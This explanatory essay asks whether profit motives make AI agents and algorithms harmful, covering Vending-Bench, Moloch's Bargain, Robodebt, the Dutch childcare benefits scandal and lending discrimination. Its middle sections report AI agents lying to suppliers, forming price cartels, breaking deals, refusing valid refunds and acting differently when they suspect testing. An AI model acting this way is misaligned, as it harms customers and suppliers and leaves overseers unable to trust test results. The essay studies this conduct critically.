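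Adverts could also influence purchases through AI agents, which read web pages and make choices on a person's behalf. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) studies adverts designed to steer such agents, across 12 models from seven companies. An advertiser could affect a decision this way without the chatbot developer's agreement, so a developer's promise to keep its own adverts separate from its chatbot's answers would not protect against it.

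### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

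These allegations concern what OpenAI told the public about safety, so the states may not need to prove that it put usage ahead of users' welfare. Internal records could still show what managers knew about the risks when they made decisions like releasing HH. The public evidence on that decision comes mainly from OpenAI's account and from employees, many of them anonymous.

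## AI agents instructed to make money

Outsiders usually have to infer a company's motive from its documents and the timing of its decisions, as with OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update. In experiments with AI agents, which take an action, see the result and choose what to do next, researchers set the goal themselves. If they tell an agent to make money and it cheats a supplier, they know the incentive but still have to work out how much the instruction contributed to the cheating.

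### A simulated vending machine

The best-known of these experiments is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. It gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers and take notes, and it directed a second agent that stocked the machine, set prices and collected the cash. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculated daily sales from prices, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products.

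Early agents were more confused than dishonest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task, but it sold nothing in at least one of its five runs. It also once mistakenly treated the business as closed and tried to contact the FBI because its account was still being charged the daily fee.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is harder. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

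Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model so far has made about a quarter of that. *AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests in which agents run online shops or a supermarket. Most of these tests also score agents mainly by economic results, so misconduct lowers the score only if it costs the agent money.

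### False quotes, refused refunds and price cartels

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month only from that supplier. It was also buying from other suppliers, but it got a 40% discount, according to Claude World. In the competitive version of the test, it persuaded three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism reported that the model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

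That summer, three competing agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and it immediately charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers, the same incentive the two neighbouring landlords had. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covered the same test, in which Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also ignored complaints that warranted refunds and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, according to TechFeed.

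Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no collusion by the three models, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. In another run, after its supplier refused it a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy not to mention duplicate shipments.

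| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six competitive games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
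| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

All these models had the same goal, so the goal alone cannot explain why some lied and others did not. Misconduct also did not reliably increase earnings. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone but beat it in the competitive version using clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That article cites Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money.

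The differences probably come from training. Andon Labs thinks models misbehave when their training environment has rewarded misbehavior, though it cannot see how the developers trained them.

### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

An instruction to make a profit can also have almost no effect on an agent's behavior. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent's instructions included a sentence that also appears in Vending-Bench 2, beginning "Your task is to generate profits from it". The shop still lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", as the agent was nicknamed. Anthropic employees had talked Claudius into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

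That December, Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared in a second phase with newer models and better tools. A second agent that acted as chief executive may have contributed to the improvement. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added it, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*. The Decoder still judged that such agents are often too friendly without strict guidelines.

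The comparison with Vending-Bench is not controlled, because the shop used an older model and its customers were real people who enjoyed haggling with it. But a model trained on user approval has learned to please whoever is talking to it. In the shop that was the customer, so the model's bias worked against the firm.

### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, built the commercial goal into the training instead of leaving it to the instructions. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks. For sales, the training went like this:

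1. The model reads a real product description and writes two sales pitches, with its reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated customers comment on the pitches and choose one. Each customer is GPT-4o-mini playing a different character.
3. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discard the losing pitch and train the model to write more like the winner.
4. In the second method, text feedback, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments, which tell it why a pitch won.

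The model wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies for elections and posts about news articles for social media. El and Zou then had GPT-4o compare each message with its source and flag false or misleading content. People checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

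| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Some of the falsehoods were small but specific. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

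The paper's best-known result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning gave Llama the 6.3-point gain, with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. Text feedback gave it a 5.9-point gain and the 14.0% rise, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The headline election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation. The social media result is much stronger for Qwen, whose misleading posts nearly tripled, but Llama's became rarer as engagement rose.

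Deception also seems to have been more a by-product of the training than the source of the gains. Even if every misleading pitch by the trained Llama had won a sale that an honest one would have lost, those pitches could account for only 2.6 of the 5.9 points. More persuasive writing must have produced most of the gain, unless GPT-4o missed many of the falsehoods. A company that checked pitches against the product description before using them could therefore keep most of the extra sales. Without that check, it would see that sales had risen but not that some pitches were misleading.

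### Whether the tests resemble real business

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones. El and Zou tested this for one model and task by showing people pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the same rate as the simulated customers. However, nobody bought anything, so nobody could later discover a false claim and ask for a refund.

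Vending-Bench may also leave out one of the ordinary reasons for a profit-seeking business to behave well, which is the risk of losing customers. Andon Labs lists the day, season, weather and price among the influences on sales, but not how the machine has treated earlier customers. If that list is complete, refusing a refund doesn't reduce the agent's later sales, whereas a real shop might lose a regular customer.

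Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which can make them more ruthless or more timid. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". According to 新智元's Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, remembered reading the Vending-Bench paper and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It then placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th.

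Nobody has measured the overall effect of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, mainly because Anthropic found that awareness of testing shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts but did not estimate in which direction. Days before Andon Labs reported that Opus 5 had broken agreements, Anthropic said the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. According to TechFeed, Petersson replied that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can reliably do the same.

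The instructions could also be to blame. An agent judged "solely" on its bank balance might reasonably treat the exercise as a game without other rules. The competitive version also threatens to shut down agents that make too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's tests for Anthropic. But Fable 5 understood the rules. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

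Grading errors are less of a concern for Vending-Bench than for *Moloch's Bargain*. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which excludes honest mistakes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, GPT-4o had to judge vaguer claims, such as "high-quality materials". It flagged only 1% to 8% of messages, so a few errors can noticeably change the result.

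### Changing the instruction

The most informative experiment would have one model run the same business under three conditions: profit as the only goal, profit as the goal with a ban on lying, and no profit goal. Andon Labs' published comparisons instead give different models the same goal. The closest test of the effect of wording is the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which a small change to GPT-4's instructions altered the prices it charged.

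El and Zou explicitly told their models to stay truthful, but misleading content still increased in most cases. The instruction was not enough to offset the training, though the result does not show how much worse the models would have been without it.

In December 2026, Andon Labs added rules to a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 businesses lost money over the 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, while Claude's businesses made 11 sales and lost about $203 each. Profit over three days is a poor measure of how well an agent builds a business, because it favors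 the agent that spends least. Andon Labs also ran no version without the rules, so the test cannot show what difference they made.

AI agents may continue a behaviour after the incentive for it is removed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, rewarded pairs of agents for accepting each other's work unchecked, then told them that the reward had stopped. The pairs continued, and a penalty made no significant difference. Wiping the agents' memory ended the behaviour in every case. The experiment used a shared task rather than a market, but business agents also keep notes and act on them.

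### Why the same agent behaves differently each time

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so two runs with identical instructions soon diverge. Chance events early in a run can then affect later decisions. If the agent gets a discount on day six by making up a price quote, it has a record of a tactic that worked, and it may read that record hundreds of times before the year ends.

In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent rivals about six times as many emails, which may explain part of the gap, but a larger share of its emails was about coordination too.

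This makes testing before deployment less reassuring. Suppose an agent joins a cartel in one run out of three, as Opus 4.8 did. A company that tested it five times would have a 13% chance of seeing no cartel. If the company then put the agent in charge of 30 shops under the same conditions, it should expect about ten cartels. The legal risk could be greater than with pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating, because these agents propose agreements in writing.

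Replacing the model can also change how an agent behaves. GPT-6 Sol lies to suppliers, which GPT-6 Astra never did. A simulated year costs about $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, which earns 93% as much, so a company that compared only costs and earnings would switch to Sol.

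## Algorithms without a profit motive, and human decisions

Government agencies use algorithms to make decisions about people but have no shareholders, so their decisions can be roughly compared with those made for profit. The Andon Labs tests lack such a comparison. In lending, researchers can also compare software with loan officers who make the same decisions.

### Robodebt

Australia pays welfare benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid and recover the money. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, later investigated it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's extracts from the commission's report, describes how the scheme worked:

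1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the recipient had declared to the department.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole financial year.
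4. If the average was too high for the benefit the recipient had received, the department demanded repayment. It could also add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work for the other half and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the rules simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150.

| | Real earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit paid | Benefit due on the average |
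|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,000 | A$500 | None claimed | – |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$500 | A$500 | A$325 |

The software calculates an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, a total of A$2,275. With the penalty, the department demands A$2,502.50 from her, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

The average is a good proxy for fortnightly income only when earnings are steady, and many people on benefits do not have steady earnings. The tax policy blog Austaxpolicy pointed out that students are a clear example, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

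For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but only to decide which files to check. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, their employers. Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years and treated an unexplained mismatch as proof of a debt. Recipients had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

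Many people never replied. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to produce most of the debts. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, said the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts. In June 2026 he approved a settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

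### Whether the savings target worked like profit

The government expected a budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. To achieve those savings, the department had to handle cases with very few staff. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, on the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

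A later investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 by indicating that the scheme would not use averaging. Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The anti-corruption commission found that the main causes of Withnell's conduct included a rushed timetable and a manager's unreasonable pressure to deliver the scheme on time and in line with early cost predictions.

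It also blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, which would have been dangerous even without a savings target. It cleared the four other people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. In 2021, another judge approved an earlier settlement and quoted the saying that between a conspiracy and a stuff-up, "one should usually choose a stuff up", but he did not have the evidence that the royal commission later uncovered.

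Robodebt still meets the three conditions for claiming that profit caused harm, if budget savings take the place of profit. The department had a financial target, it cut human contact to meet it, and its old manual checks would have prevented much of the harm.

A government pursuing a savings target can keep a failing plan going longer than a company pursuing profit. The royal commission's report said that Robodebt was meant to save A$4.7 billion but saved only A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to InQueensland (2023). Zillow closed its home-buying business within weeks of discovering the size of its losses, but the Australian government kept Robodebt going for almost three years after newspapers were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The government could also take money from benefits and tax refunds, whereas a company has to worry that unhappy customers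 will leave.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model had a few dozen inputs, including whether the applicant had a second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

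When a model learns from past applications, its training data can reflect whom officials suspected. Suppose 1,000 parents with one nationality and 1,000 with two apply for the benefit, and 10% of the applications in each group contain a mistake. Officials check 100 applications from the first group and 400 from the second, so they find 10 mistakes in the first and 40 in the second. If the model counts every unchecked application as correct, the error rates appear to be 1% and 4%. The model then gives dual nationals higher scores, officials check even more of them, and the gap in the records grows.

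It is unclear whether the Dutch training examples were skewed in this way, but officials' suspicions did affect the scores. The tax authority kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and being on it raised a parent's risk score. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an audit found that the authority had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", particularly those with Turkish or Moroccan nationality.

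The Dutch data protection regulator ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of dual nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority should have deleted this data in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held second-nationality records for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the tax authority said it had deleted all the data by mid-2020 and had stopped using it in the model before then. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

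The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The model cannot account for all of this, because selecting an application for checking was not the same as making a final decision on it, as BTW Media points out. One parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. A second described years of increasingly harsh fraud policy and failures by the government, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

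The financial motive is less clear than in Australia. Recovering benefits saves a government money, but the stated reason for using nationality was to fight organised fraud. A government that wants to look tough on fraud has a political incentive to accuse too many people, whether or not this saves money.

In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

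### Appeals that left the rule in place

Both governments had courts or tribunals that could have stopped the harm. In Australia, the tribunal that heard welfare appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. Winning an appeal against UnitedHealth likewise reversed one denial without changing how the insurer handled the next case. Appeals gave even less protection in the Netherlands, where the highest administrative court upheld rulings against the parents.

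Outside scrutiny failed too. Officials misled the Ombudsman's office, which concluded in April 2017 that Robodebt was operating lawfully. Auditors who rely on an agency's own account of its software can miss a problem that they would find by recalculating a few dozen debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that departments explain in plain language how their systems work. It also wanted agencies to make their algorithms available to independent experts, and asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit them. The same measures could protect patients, drivers and tenants when private companies make automated decisions about them.

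### Becker's argument and mortgage lending

The strongest argument that profit reduces bias comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), he argued that prejudice costs money. If an employer refuses to hire able Black workers, its competitors can hire them for less and charge lower prices. With enough competition, the prejudiced employer has to change or lose business. Similarly, a lender that turns away good borrowers loses the profit on their loans. Software that maximises profit should therefore treat minority applicants better than a prejudiced loan officer would.

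American mortgages provide a good test because researchers can rule out differences in default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many mortgages against default. They charge the lender a fee that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both measures, the lender faces the same default risk from each, so a difference in their interest rates must have another cause.

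Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher mortgage rates than equally risky borrowers, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. The gap at algorithmic lenders was similar to the gap at other lenders, except on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, where it was smaller in 2009–2015 and, for refinancing, in 2018–2019.

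In an earlier, more often quoted version of the study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated that minority borrowers paid an extra 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when buying a home and 3.6 when refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is $237 a year. The gaps at algorithmic lenders were 5.3 and 2.0 basis points, about 40% smaller on average. The published version no longer supports that reduction for mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the case that algorithms make mortgage pricing fairer is weaker than it was in the earlier version.

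Approvals followed a different pattern. In the 2019 version, face-to-face lenders rejected Black and Latino applicants about 6% more often than similar applicants from other groups, while algorithmic lenders rejected both groups at the same rate. Bartlett and colleagues call this result preliminary because they had to estimate some of the information behind each decision.

### Discrimination that pays

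Becker's argument explains the approvals. With the default risk covered, a lender loses money by rejecting a good applicant, so software set to make money has no reason to do so. But charging a borrower more than necessary earns the lender money, as long as the borrower does not go elsewhere.

Suppose a lender can add a margin of either $1,000 or $2,500 to each loan. All borrowers accept the lower margin, but those who compare offers go to a competitor if the lender charges the higher one. The table shows the profit from 100 equally safe borrowers in each of two neighbourhoods.

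| | Borrowers who compare offers | Profit at $1,000 | Profit at $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 80% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Second neighbourhood | 50% | $100,000 | $125,000 |

The lender profits most by charging $1,000 in the first neighbourhood and $2,500 in the second. If more minority borrowers live in the second, they pay more on average, even though the software has no information about race. A fairer competitor cannot easily win these customers with a lower price, because the people who pay $2,500 never ask it for a quote.

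Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders charge more to borrowers who shop around less or live in areas with fewer lenders, but they did not test this directly. The smaller gap for refinancing fits their explanation, since people who refinance have usually taken out a mortgage before and are in less of a hurry. British insurers overcharged loyal customers for much the same reason.

A loan officer, like an algorithm, can guess which borrowers are unlikely to get a second quote and charge them more. The profit motive explains this pricing better than automation does, though software can apply the guess to every customer. American courts accept credit risk as a reason for charging minority borrowers more, but not the pursuit of a higher margin, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

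### Pandemic loans to small businesses

Automation had a larger and clearer benefit in the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave American small businesses more than $800 billion in loans during the Covid-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed every loan in full and set the terms. Lenders received far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose which to deal with first.

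In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) inferred the race of business owners from their names and locations. Black-owned businesses received 3.3% of the loans from small banks, 6.2% of those from the four largest banks and 26.5% of those from highly automated online lenders. The online lenders made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses.

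Black-owned businesses tended to request smaller loans and to be in areas with fewer bank branches, so these shares alone do not show that the other banks were prejudiced. Lenders earned higher fees on larger loans, which gave a bank with slow manual processes a commercial reason to put small applicants last. Black-owned businesses were 40 percentage points more likely than others to get their loan from an online lender, but the gap fell to 12.1 points after accounting for differences like these.

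Two further comparisons provide better evidence about automation itself. Some small banks handed their processing to a software company partway through the programme. The share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, compared with similar banks that did not automate. The increase was 4.3 points after accounting for loan size and business type.

The second comparison used about 280,000 applications to Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each one to a lender more or less at random. Online lenders approved Black-owned businesses at the same rate as others, but conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give Black-owned businesses a loan. Black-owned businesses whose applications went to a conventional lender were also 5.8 points more likely than others to end up with no loan from the programme.

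The effect of automation was larger in places with more racial hostility, by measures such as racist internet searches. This suggests that the software removed some opportunities for staff to discriminate. Howell and colleagues also found that differences in fraud could not fully explain their results. One of the researchers works for a company that sells document-processing software to lenders and supplied some of the data.

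The software in this study verified payrolls and processed forms. It did not have to predict who would repay, so the results do not show that an algorithm trained on past defaults would be equally fair.

### Different loan officers

Lenders can also reduce bias by changing who makes the decisions. Frame, Huang and colleagues (2022; final version 2025) found in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* that racial disparities in mortgage lending shrank significantly when minority borrowers worked with minority loan officers. These borrowers were also less likely to default.

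If the officers had simply been more lenient, defaults should have risen. The officers may have understood their applicants' finances better or helped them choose more suitable loans. A more representative staff might therefore achieve some of the same improvement as an algorithm, but comparing the algorithm with the average loan officer can make automation look like the only remedy.

### Which harms depend on profit

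One test of whether a choice depends on the profit motive is whether an organisation with no interest in the money would have made it. Such an organisation would have no reason to find out which mortgage borrowers will accept a high margin, or which insurance customers will renew without checking the price. RealPage's limits on rent cuts would make little sense for a housing charity that wanted to fill its flats. In these cases the firm gains because the customer or tenant pays more.

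Organisations without a profit motive also use poor proxies. Public agencies and non-profit hospitals used predicted cost to choose patients for extra care, and the Dutch tax authority treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. The damage depends on how easily people can correct a mistake. Before Robodebt, a member of staff checked the same kind of mismatched records and could ask the recipient or the employer what had happened. The department removed that step to meet its savings target, which turned an ordinary data problem into hundreds of thousands of false debts.

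Commercial automation has done most to reduce how often companies turn away people who would have been profitable customers. Online lenders could process small pandemic loans cheaply enough to make them worthwhile, and their software gave prejudiced employees less opportunity to delay applications. The same incentive does not protect applicants from overcharging. An algorithmic mortgage lender loses money when it unfairly rejects applicants but makes money when it overcharges them, so it can approve Black and White applicants at equal rates and still charge the Black applicants more.
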